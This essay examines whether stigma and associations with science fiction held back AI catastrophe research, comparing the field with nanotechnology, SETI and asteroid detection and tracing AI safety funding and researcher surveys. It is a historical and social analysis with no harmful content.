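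A field may neglect a warning because it seems disreputable, premature or badly argued, and these members of the public mostly doubted the warnings because they seemed premature or badly argued. For example, Arthur Samuel argued in 1960 that a programmed machine will only do as programmed, and a supporter of the warnings can answer that objection when someone repeats it today. One respondent recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, adding "here we are 39 years later". Doubt caused by a failed prediction like this could spread from one forecaster to the next even among people who don't associate the warnings with cryonics or *The Terminator*.

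The survey still can't rule out stigma. As Rethink Priorities points out, people often don't know the real reasons for their opinions and make up plausible ones afterwards. Someone who finds the subject silly may write "climate change is more urgent" because it is a more respectable answer. The statement is one sentence long and names none of its supporters, so respondents had little reason to mention them. It does name pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison, which must account for some of the 36%. The sample was not weighted to represent the country, and the survey did not single out AI researchers or officials, whose opinions would have mattered most before 2022.

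### From fraud, drugs and weapons to AI

The retraction studies are the most rigorous of this research but the furthest from AI risk. A retraction officially declares a particular paper unsound, and nobody has done that for the intelligence explosion. Retractions for honest mistakes also did not harm related papers. I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century was an honest mistake, and cryonics is an eccentric hope, not a fraud. On this evidence alone, neither should have done much harm to other people who gave the same warning. The psychedelics experiment is a better reason to think that eccentric associations damage credibility, but its participants were judging an invented researcher from a short description, while many of the AI researchers who dismissed the warnings had at least heard the arguments.

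AI safety has one case that resembles the fraud studies. Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Researchers who had accepted grants from the FTX Future Fund were in much the same position as the collaborators Hussinger and Pellens studied, since they had formed the connection before the scandal. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and the rush of interest in AI would hide any loss of citations in a simple before-and-after comparison. A better test would compare these researchers with others in AI safety who had different funders. Even that would show only what happened after 2022, when the warnings were already becoming more respectable.

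The size of these effects is also hard to apply to AI safety. A loss of 6% or 9% is far too small to explain why a subject stayed marginal for decades. But medical fields already had journals, grants and well-known scientists when the retractions came, while AI safety had hardly any of these before 2016. A new subject made up mostly of unknown people might suffer losses closer to those of the least cited collaborators, who lost a third of their citations. It might also have had too little standing to lose much.

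Who reacted may be a better guide to the AI case than how strongly they reacted. University scientists avoided papers related to fraudulent ones, while company scientists did not. Disarmament organisations avoided the issue of killer robots, though the public did not mind the name. In both cases, those who stayed away had professional reputations to protect. If association did hold back warnings about AI, it probably influenced voters less than it influenced researchers and organisations deciding what to work on. This is an inference from only a few studies that measured different things, and the psychedelics experiment is an exception because it found an effect on the public.

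An experiment could test part of this by having machine learning researchers read the same short paper on why a machine might resist being switched off. Some copies would carry the name of a university laboratory, and others would carry the name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a link to LessWrong. The researchers would rate the argument, and separately say whether they would cite the paper or let a student work on the problem. If they rated the argument lower in the institute's version, the association would have changed their view of the argument itself. If they rated it equally but were less willing to cite the institute's version, they would be protecting their reputations.

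## What happened to other fields that were treated as science fiction?

Critics have dismissed nanotechnology, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and the detection of dangerous asteroids as science fiction. Governments later set up programmes for nanotechnology and asteroid detection, while the search for extraterrestrial intelligence had a government programme and lost it. Nanotechnology is the closest case to AI because its best-known promoter also warned that it could end life on Earth.

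### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer affiliated with MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. Living cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which links amino acids into proteins following genetic instructions. As López (2004) explains in *Bridging the Gaps*, Drexler expected engineers to start with modified proteins, use them to build machines from tougher materials, and eventually make assemblers that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves.

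A single assembler would be too small to make a useful object, but one that copied itself could soon have billions of copies working with it. Drexler warned that if the copying got out of control, the machines could consume the living world and leave only "gray goo". He called both assemblers and thinking machines "basic threats" to humanity and other living things. He thought the technology was inevitable, so he wanted society to prepare for it.

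In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience* (Jones, 2011), the physicist Richard Jones describes Drexler's ambiguous standing. Drexler had a doctorate from MIT and a following among successful computer scientists, but he belonged to none of the relevant scientific communities and was closely associated with cryonics and transhumanism. The Foresight Institute, which he founded with Christine Peterson to inform the public about nanotechnology, also took an interest in AI and life extension.

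### From borrowed vision to "lunatic fringe"

In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced the field of nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, Foresight's newsletters, congressional hearings and nearly 600 items from *Science* and the news media. They found that the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology in the late 1980s considered it science fiction. But the word was useful, and scientists gradually redefined it to mean work on anything between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which included a good deal of existing physics and chemistry.

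The leading advocate of this version was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley said Drexler's book had started his interest in nanotechnology, and he spoke at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. In 1999 he told Congress that nanotechnology would "revolutionize our industries and our lives".

Physical scientists also needed money. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that funding for biomedical research was growing fast while physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about those fields. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar research programme. One physicist recalled that researchers seeking the money had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler".

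Three months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. Scientists had recently watched public opposition halt genetically modified crops in Europe, and they now had a large programme to lose. That November the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that researchers needed to "divorce" themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

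This is monopoly in Gieryn's sense, and it resembles how physiologists kept some of phrenology's ideas while excluding phrenologists. López confirms that nanoscientists used the label "science fiction" to police the boundary of their field. A 1996 news story in *Scientific American* had already compared Drexler's writing to that of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, the Foresight Institute's record of the dispute, calls the story "inaccurate and biased".

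López also found that mainstream promoters told the same kind of story. He compared Drexler's book with a report from a 2001 workshop sponsored by the National Science Foundation. One of the report's editors, Mihail Roco, was a leading figure in the government's initiative. Its contributors foresaw direct brain-to-brain links and machines that would eradicate poverty. Both texts build a whole future around one imagined breakthrough, a device that critics of science fiction call a novum. López objected that this device makes a future seem inevitable, which leaves little reason to debate whether anyone wants it, but he did not conclude that either text was unscientific. If an extravagant style was enough to exclude Drexler, Roco should have been excluded too.

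Jones warns against reducing the history of nanotechnology to ordinary scientists stealing an idea from visionaries. Semiconductor physics, colloid chemistry and the other fields that came to be called nanotechnology were well established before Drexler wrote, and much of their work did not draw on his. Scientists also had a technical reason to reject assemblers, which Smalley explained publicly.

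### Drexler against Smalley

In a 2001 article, Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler answered with an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed on 1 December 2003 with three further letters, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

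Drexler called the fingers argument a straw man. He said that assemblers would position whole molecules rather than individual atoms, and that enzymes and ribosomes carry out chemical reactions without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water. A water-based assembler could not make steel, silicon or most other materials that modern technology depends on. A different medium would require a kind of chemistry that chemists had not found in centuries, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

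Drexler replied that his system contained no enzymes. He imagined a desktop factory in which computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices brought molecules together. The machinery would keep reactive molecules apart until they were needed, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He referred Smalley to his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), for the details.

Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably this way was "very, very short". He then described reading thirty essays by local schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

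Smalley's question about which reactions would work was a good one, and Drexler answered it with theory, not a demonstration. But Smalley had claimed that assemblers were impossible, and that doesn't follow even if only a few reactions would work. His concern about frightened children has no bearing on whether he was right about the chemistry, but it helps explain why he cared so much. Baum reports that Smalley believed talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it, which is an unusually open statement of the fear of stigma by association.

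### How a magazine made two camps

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, analysed the exchange as a product of what they call para-scientific media. Such publications, including *Chemical & Engineering News*, the news magazine of the American Chemical Society, depend on a close association with formal scientific publishing but also try to reach other readers. Kaplan and Radin argue that Drexler and Smalley both used the magazine for boundary-work, while the magazine used the two men to reduce a complex set of uncertainties to two polarised views.

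The magazine called the feature a "Point-Counterpoint", gave each side one advocate, and introduced the debate with a single yes-or-no question, whether assemblers are physically possible. The letters raised several others: how many reactions would work, how often they would go wrong, how anyone could build the first machine without already having one, and whether the technology would involve free-roaming replicators at all. On this last point the two men were closer than the format suggested, because Drexler wrote that his factories involved "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", although a factory could build another factory. Neither side represented a reader who thought assemblers were possible in principle but very distant and unlikely to escape. *The Economist* offered readers a similar choice in 2023 when it divided the AI debate into "doomers" and "boomers".

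The quarrel had already been public for two years when the magazine published the letters. Kaplan and Radin also think that para-scientific media influenced policy, but this exchange came too late to affect that year's most important decision. Congress had finished its nanotechnology bill in November, and the bill became law two days after the letters appeared.

### What Congress paid for

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (U.S. Congress, 2003) authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. In April 2003, according to a House Science Committee summary, Peterson suggested that the technical community study what nanotechnology could feasibly do. An earlier version of the bill called for a feasibility study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's later name for his goal. The final text called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in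 which molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice.

A New Atlantis article sympathetic to Drexler argued that the change made the study useless, because self-assembly had already been achieved. It reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The group's president mocked Drexler's supporters as "denizens of their mom's basements". In a passage collected by Nanotechnology Now (2003), Philip Ball, the science writer who dismissed fears of AI extinction in 2026, also said the wording seemed designed to avoid Drexler's model.

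Although Congress was unwilling to ask whether anyone could build Drexler's machines, it still addressed the dangers he had raised. It ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, and it told the programme to consider the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". Congress had therefore referred to something close to superintelligence in a statute twenty years before the 2023 statement on extinction.

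The National Research Council, which carried out the feasibility study, looked at the wider question anyway. Its chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (National Research Council, 2006) agreed with neither camp. The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but lacked experimental demonstrations of many key ideas. Nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such factories might achieve. The committee placed the work "outside the mainstream" of science and engineering, and compared it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally.

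So the lobbying narrowed the question without preventing a hearing. But Granqvist and Laurila report that Foresight received no government funding in the years they studied, and by 2005 it had rewritten its mission and played down self-replication. Meanwhile, scientists directed safety concerns towards the toxicity of tiny particles, a more immediate danger that laboratories could test. They had less success with the public, which went on associating nanotechnology with runaway machines because novels and newspapers kept featuring them.

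### The "Great Martian Chase"

NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) used radio telescopes to look for signals from other civilisations. The Scientist's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reported that congressional staff blamed the search's troubles on a "giggle factor". Politicians could get their names in print by linking the search to flying saucers. In April 1992 Representative John Duncan persuaded the House to remove the $13.5 million proposed for the search, which he called a "ridiculous luxury".

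The search went ahead that October with telescopes in Puerto Rico and California, but lasted only a year. Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018) quotes Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada celebrating the end of "the Great Martian Chase". According to a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the programme would have cost $12.3 million of an $87 billion bill, or about one dollar in every 7,000. Senators from both parties defended it, but the final bill left $1 million, which AIP reported was for termination costs only.

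Duncan had also argued that the country could not afford the search, and worry about the deficit was real. But cancelling the search saved so little money that ridicule probably helps explain why Bryan chose it. NASA had by then given the programme a dull new name, the High Resolution Microwave Survey, but the jokes continued.

### Asteroids

Astronomers who wanted to look for asteroids that might hit Earth were also ridiculed, but they had physical evidence. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported that rock from the time the dinosaurs died out contained unusual amounts of iridium, a metal much more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust. In 1990 the US House of Representatives asked NASA to study how to find threatening objects. *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), the resulting report, openly took its name from a warning system in a science fiction novel by Arthur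 C. Clarke.

In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark scars, some as large as Earth. Four years later NASA set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within a decade. In 2005 Congress extended the goal to asteroids as small as 140 metres wide. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

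### What made the difference

This comparison covers only well-known cases and omits ideas that people laughed at and then forgot, so it cannot show how often a ridiculed field recovers. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they are evidence against some simple explanations.

| | Nanoscale science | Molecular manufacturing | SETI | Asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
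| Results along the way | New materials and instruments | Mainly calculations by 2006 | No signal found | A growing catalogue of asteroids |
| Official sponsor | National initiative from 2000 | No federal money for Foresight by 2005 | NASA, until 1993 | NASA |
| Vivid event | None needed | Alarming essay and novel | None | Comet strikes Jupiter |
| Break with original advocates | Yes | No | No | No |

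SETI shows that an official sponsor is not enough, since it had the support of NASA and respected astronomers. A comet's collision with Jupiter probably strengthened support for asteroid surveys, but the House had already asked for a study four years earlier. The comparable events in nanotechnology were an essay and a novel, which made scientists more eager to exclude Drexler. Breaking with the original advocates helped nanoscientists protect their funding, but asteroid researchers succeeded without breaking with theirs.

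Whether a field could produce results along the way best matches how it fared. An asteroid survey is useful even if nothing it finds is heading for Earth, while a search for alien signals can run for decades with nothing to report. Warnings about AI were in a similar position to molecular manufacturing until researchers recast part of the concern as a machine learning problem and could run experiments on it.

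Nanoscientists accepted the promise of Drexler's book but rejected its warning about runaway machines. In AI, some of the scientists who did most to make the technology work, including Hinton and Bengio, eventually accepted the warnings of catastrophe too.

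## Did the association hold back research funding?

Very little money went into research on AI catastrophe before 2015, while in 2026 private funders expected to give about $1.8 billion. The best surviving records from the early period concern one charity, the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The subject's bad reputation may explain why funders gave so little then, but they could also have thought the work premature or the arguments poor, and a few of them wrote down their reasons.

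### From one charity to a billion dollars a year

The Institute depended on a few donors. *SIAI*, a prospective donor's review of its tax filings, reports that three people gave it $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Later filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, show revenue of about $915,000 in 2010 and $1.1 million in 2014.

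University researchers got their first large sum in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Most of it was for technical research on AI, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that Musk advised. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), nearly 300 applicants competed in the first round and 37 teams won about $7 million. Just under $1.2 million of that came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that grew partly out of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

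*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million in funding for the whole field in 2017. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, lists eleven private funders with their giving in 2025 and expected giving in 2026. The totals in the table come from adding up its rows.

| Year | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $323,000 | Gifts to the Singularity Institute from three large donors | *SIAI* |
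| 2010 | $0.9 million | The Institute's revenue from all sources | ProPublica |
| 2014 | $1.1 million | The same, under its new name | ProPublica |
| 2015 | About $7 million | 37 grants, for up to three years each | Kumar |
| 2017 | About $9 million | All spending on AI safety that year | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2025 | About $540 million | Giving by the main private funders | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
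| 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Expected giving by the main private funders | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |

The last two figures are rough. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another. The bulletin also counts all 89 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although about 14% of that fund's money went to other causes, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. But the list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. None of these errors is large enough to explain a sixtyfold rise between 2017 and 2025.

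Governments were late to fund AI safety. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a programme of about $20 million for research on safe machine learning. Britain announced £100 million that year for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, though the taskforce was originally also meant to help the country build and adopt AI. Congress gave the American equivalent up to $10 million in 2024. The two institutes mostly test AI systems for dangers such as cyberattacks as well as loss of control, so their budgets are not comparable with research grants.

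### A funder who explained his refusal

Funders seldom explain the grants they don't make. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, explained his view of the Singularity Institute because donors kept asking about it. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that managing AI's risks deserved serious discussion and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but he didn't think the Institute was a good use of a donor's money. In an interview with the Institute's staff, published by GiveWell (2011), he told them he agreed with many of their "most controversial views" but had doubts about their specific work.

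In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute on LessWrong. The Institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligence "Friendly" goals, or goals in harmony with what people want. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked such a design, switching it on would have a more than 90% chance of going catastrophically wrong, because nobody could have tested the theory first.

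Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since nearly all software did. A system administrator replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that people who automate tasks routinely start with a program that answers questions, then let it act unsupervised once it is reliable. AI companies have since done much the same. Karnofsky may have been wrong about the default, but he was objecting to the Institute's argument rather than to the people associated with it.

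His other complaints were about the organisation. It published little and seemed to consider its people unusually rational without the achievements to support that. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it lost $118,803 to theft. But he called reducing existential risk a "relatively high-potential cause" and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for better organisations.

None of these reasons concerned cryonics or science fiction, but reputation did affect one. Karnofsky thought that if the Institute had argued its enormous claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. He discounted its best-known supporters, Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, because they seemed to disagree with its specific views. A lack of endorsements is fair evidence of a weak case if experts have examined it and feel free to speak. But if some experts kept quiet to avoid ridicule, a careful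 funder would have been too sceptical. Stigma among researchers could have reduced funding this way even if no funder shared it.

The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that the complaints were generally either correct or ones it had not yet answered in clear writing. The Institute did not seem desperate for money. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that it had survived its weak management only because enough funding was available, and Karnofsky recalled its representatives implying in 2011 that they had no room for more. In 2013 it took in $1.7 million and spent $0.7 million. This makes it hard to argue that stigma was depriving the Institute of funds, though more money for the subject might have created other charities.

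### Did anyone withhold money because of reputation?

At least one supporter, a graduate student in mathematics, argued that donors should withhold money from the Institute until its staff took more care. The student's LessWrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), reported that most acquaintances who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. The student thought Yudkowsky's grand statements about the importance of his own work had made them less willing to consider existential risk at all. This is a first-hand account of doubts about one advocate spreading to his subject, but it rests on one person's acquaintances. In 2014 the student added that the post had drawn on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute.

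In another LessWrong discussion, *Transparency and Accountability*, a monthly donor wrote that the tone of one comment had done more than anything else to persuade them to stop giving. The donor was reacting to someone's behavior, which is different from being embarrassed by the Institute's associations.

There is less evidence about public funders. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Muehlhauser said MIRI was still "trying out grant writing to see if that works", so agencies had probably received few applications from it to refuse. Three years later, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some government funders were interested but seemed to operate "under heavy constraints". He was not referring to ridicule in particular, and no public funder appears to have given reputation as a reason for not funding the research.

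### Why the money came

Musk's gift is the best example of trust spreading. In January 2015 prominent researchers from universities and companies signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on keeping AI beneficial. Kumar credits the letter with prompting the donation and quotes Musk: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk had been warning about AI since the previous year, so he already believed in the danger, but the researchers seem to have convinced him that there was a respectable field to fund.

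The response suggests that money had been scarcer than willing researchers. The winners included Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Manuela Veloso, one of its past presidents. Open Philanthropy added its share because Musk's money would not cover all the strong proposals. But applicants did not have to believe in an AI catastrophe. MIRI won a grant for a project on superintelligent systems, while other grants funded research on jobs, autonomous weapons and AI systems that explain their decisions.

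Some strong proposals from leading institutions also dropped out between rounds. Stigma could be the reason, but Open Philanthropy suspected that writing long proposals for modest sums put applicants off. The organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority for Open Philanthropy in 2016, and his change of mind had little to do with respectability. He explained that his biggest reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work on a technology that might be a century away. By then he saw at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and within 20 years. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that there was useful work to do regardless of when the technology arrived. The subject had mainly seemed premature to him, and its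 oldest institution had seemed to argue badly.

Karnofsky is only one funder, though, and an unusual one. He complained that others laughed at the subject, and people who dismiss an idea that way rarely publish their reasons for not funding it. After 2015 the explanations are harder to separate, because respected figures, better technical problems and more capable AI systems all appeared within a few years.

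### A few donors and one movement

A bad reputation can also sustain itself. If ordinary funders stay away, a few committed donors pay for almost everything. The subject then looks like those donors' private project, and ordinary funders have another reason to avoid it.

Research funding has come largely from a few donors. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that most organisations working to reduce the risk had connections to effective altruism, and that few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. In 2025 Coefficient Giving still provided about three quarters of the money listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Most of Coefficient Giving's own money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, and this may favour people its staff already know.

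Outsiders see AI safety as the work of one movement. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how the sector began with a small group of private donors and grew alongside transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. The paper partly attributes the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" to rationalist culture.

There is no evidence that any funder stayed away because of who was already paying. The National Science Foundation ran its programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy, which is evidence against that idea. A simpler explanation for the concentration of funding is that a donor with billions of dollars who thinks a danger is urgent will dominate any small field, whatever others think of it.

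The mix of funders is now changing. Coefficient's share is expected to fall to a little over half in 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds many kinds of research, among FAR.AI's main supporters. The OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so researchers who take its money can be accused of working for the industry instead of a movement.

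### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million to all its causes by September. After Sam Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, failed in November, the fund's entire staff resigned, saying they could no longer process grants and that many promised grants would go unpaid. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments on existential risk. Karnofsky explained that the same applicants would now be competing for less money, so Open Philanthropy had to work out how much to raise its standards. Lawyers for the bankrupt company later asked for records of $6.5 million it had paid to the Center for AI Safety.

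All of this follows from losing a big donor and would have happened even if the donor had gone bankrupt honestly. Showing that the scandal had a separate effect would require evidence that other donors left or stayed away because of it. Some may have done so quietly, but the totals for 2025 show no sign of a lasting decline. A smaller loss is still possible, because the new money that followed ChatGPT would have hidden it.

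MIRI's income fell from $25.6 million in 2021 to $1.9 million in 2022, according to ProPublica. FTX's failure is an unlikely cause, since it came with only seven weeks of the year left. MIRI's 2021 income was also unusually high, at more than three times that of the year before. MIRI ended 2021 with $29.6 million in reserve, so it had less need to raise money.

### Oxford closes an institute

The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant, shared with Cambridge, that would make Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human machines. Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

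According to the institute, its host faculty, Philosophy, stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom blamed bureaucracy. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the institute, wrote in a final report that the fast-moving institute had fitted badly into a slow faculty, and admitted that its members had put too little effort into university politics. Oxford said it regularly reviews how it organises research, and that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work.

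The dates fit the bureaucratic explanation better than one based on sudden embarrassment. The freeze began more than two years before FTX collapsed and before Bostrom's racist email from 1996 became widely known in January 2023. Either scandal could still have influenced the later decision on contracts. The faculty might also have disliked the institute's subject or its donors from the start, but neither side gave that as the reason. Whatever the motive, the obstacle was the freeze rather than the donors, because it kept the institute from asking them for money.

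### Did the subject get too much money?

The opposite complaint is that AI safety eventually received more money than its evidence justified. Ordinary research grants are reviewed by people who may think the whole subject is a mistake. A billionaire can fund work without that review, and the donors who gave most already found the danger convincing. Campos and Schiff add that some of the field's concerns may only prove right or wrong in the future, so funders get little feedback on whether their strategy works. Karnofsky conceded in 2016 that the work "could easily be futile".

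Some of the money may have done harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, hoping to influence it towards safety. Anyone who thinks OpenAI later sped up a dangerous race can reasonably criticize the funders for that grant.

The $540 million for 2025 is still only about a fiftieth of what investors put into generative AI in 2023. That doesn't prove the money was well spent, since a small field can still waste money. A real danger that research can reduce would justify the spending. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are evidence that some of the problems researchers had been paid to study were real, but not that the research had solved them.

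If the field was overfunded, its ties to effective altruism are a large part of the reason. The movement made AI safety look like a private project, but it also supplied most of the field's money. Without that connection, more ordinary funders might have supported the subject before 2015, but it is doubtful that any of them would have given $400 million in 2025.

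## Did it keep researchers away?

When David Krueger started a master's degree in deep learning in 2013, he was, as far as he knows, only the second person to enter AI largely because he was worried about human extinction.

Stigma could have kept others away by making the subject unpleasant to work on, since few students want to be laughed at by the people who will write their references. It could also have made the subject risky, if researchers expected journals to reject their papers or departments to hire somebody else. Another possibility is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group privately share an opinion but wrongly believe that most of the others don't. In a 1993 paper, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought other students were. AI researchers might have made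 the same mistake about the risk of extinction, by taking their colleagues' silence for a lack of concern.

### Mocked, then politely ignored

Krueger expected that the experts in Montreal would either have good reasons not to worry, be looking forward to machines replacing humanity, or not have thought about it. Most had not thought about it, though he met a few who welcomed being replaced. His labmates seemed surprised that he had a view on the question.

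By 2016 polite indifference had mostly replaced open mockery. Krueger felt as if other researchers thought he was in a cult and wanted to change the subject before he could explain his beliefs. But he also writes that many of them thought it was fine to work on something highly speculative, because that is what research is.

The mockery is good evidence of stigma, but the politeness is harder to interpret. Researchers also change the subject when they find a colleague's topic dull or want to describe their own work. Still, even indifference could put off a student who needed a supervisor and someone to talk to.

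Krueger's labmates had thought he was crazy, but he went on to become a professor in the same city, so the ridicule did not end his career. People it did drive away probably didn't write memoirs about working on AI safety, so his account can't show how many left the field or never entered it. He may also remember insults better than indifference.

### Researchers who remember it differently

Some people who spoke openly about the risk did well. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told an interviewer from LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought the company less than three years later. But Legg was already running his own laboratory when he gave the interview, and did not need a hiring committee's approval.

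Others kept their distance because they sincerely disagreed with the warnings. In 2019 OpenAI built GPT-2, an early language model, and at first held back the full version because it feared misuse. It then invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, went as Google's representative. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, he recalls going because he believed the model posed no serious risk and wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but Carlini has since changed his mind about the warnings and now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons". In his view, the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone, and the people who warned about later systems were correct.

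In early 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and presented the main arguments that AI could be catastrophic. The researchers were split over whether the arguments were sound. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that most researchers secretly agreed with the warnings, although some may not have told a stranger plainly interested in AI risk what they privately thought.

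### What researchers answered when asked

Surveys are a better guide to private opinion than anecdotes, and they began before the mood changed publicly. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion was distributed, since some people were concerned about superintelligence while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. The experts expected machines to go from high-level machine intelligence to superintelligence in less than 30 years.

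The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group focused on the future of AI. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, using two venues for the 2016 and 2022 surveys and six for the 2023 survey. In these surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
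|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but was still preparing the results when it published AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

Respondents disagreed more than the medians suggest. On one version of the 2023 question, which 1,321 people answered, the median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given very high numbers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half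 of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The survey also asked about I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The 2009 AAAI panel and the 2016 AI100 report had both sounded far more dismissive. The panels consisted of senior figures, while the survey reached anyone with a recent paper, so the two groups may have held different views. Still, a student in 2016 who judged the field by its official reports would have thought it more dismissive than it was.

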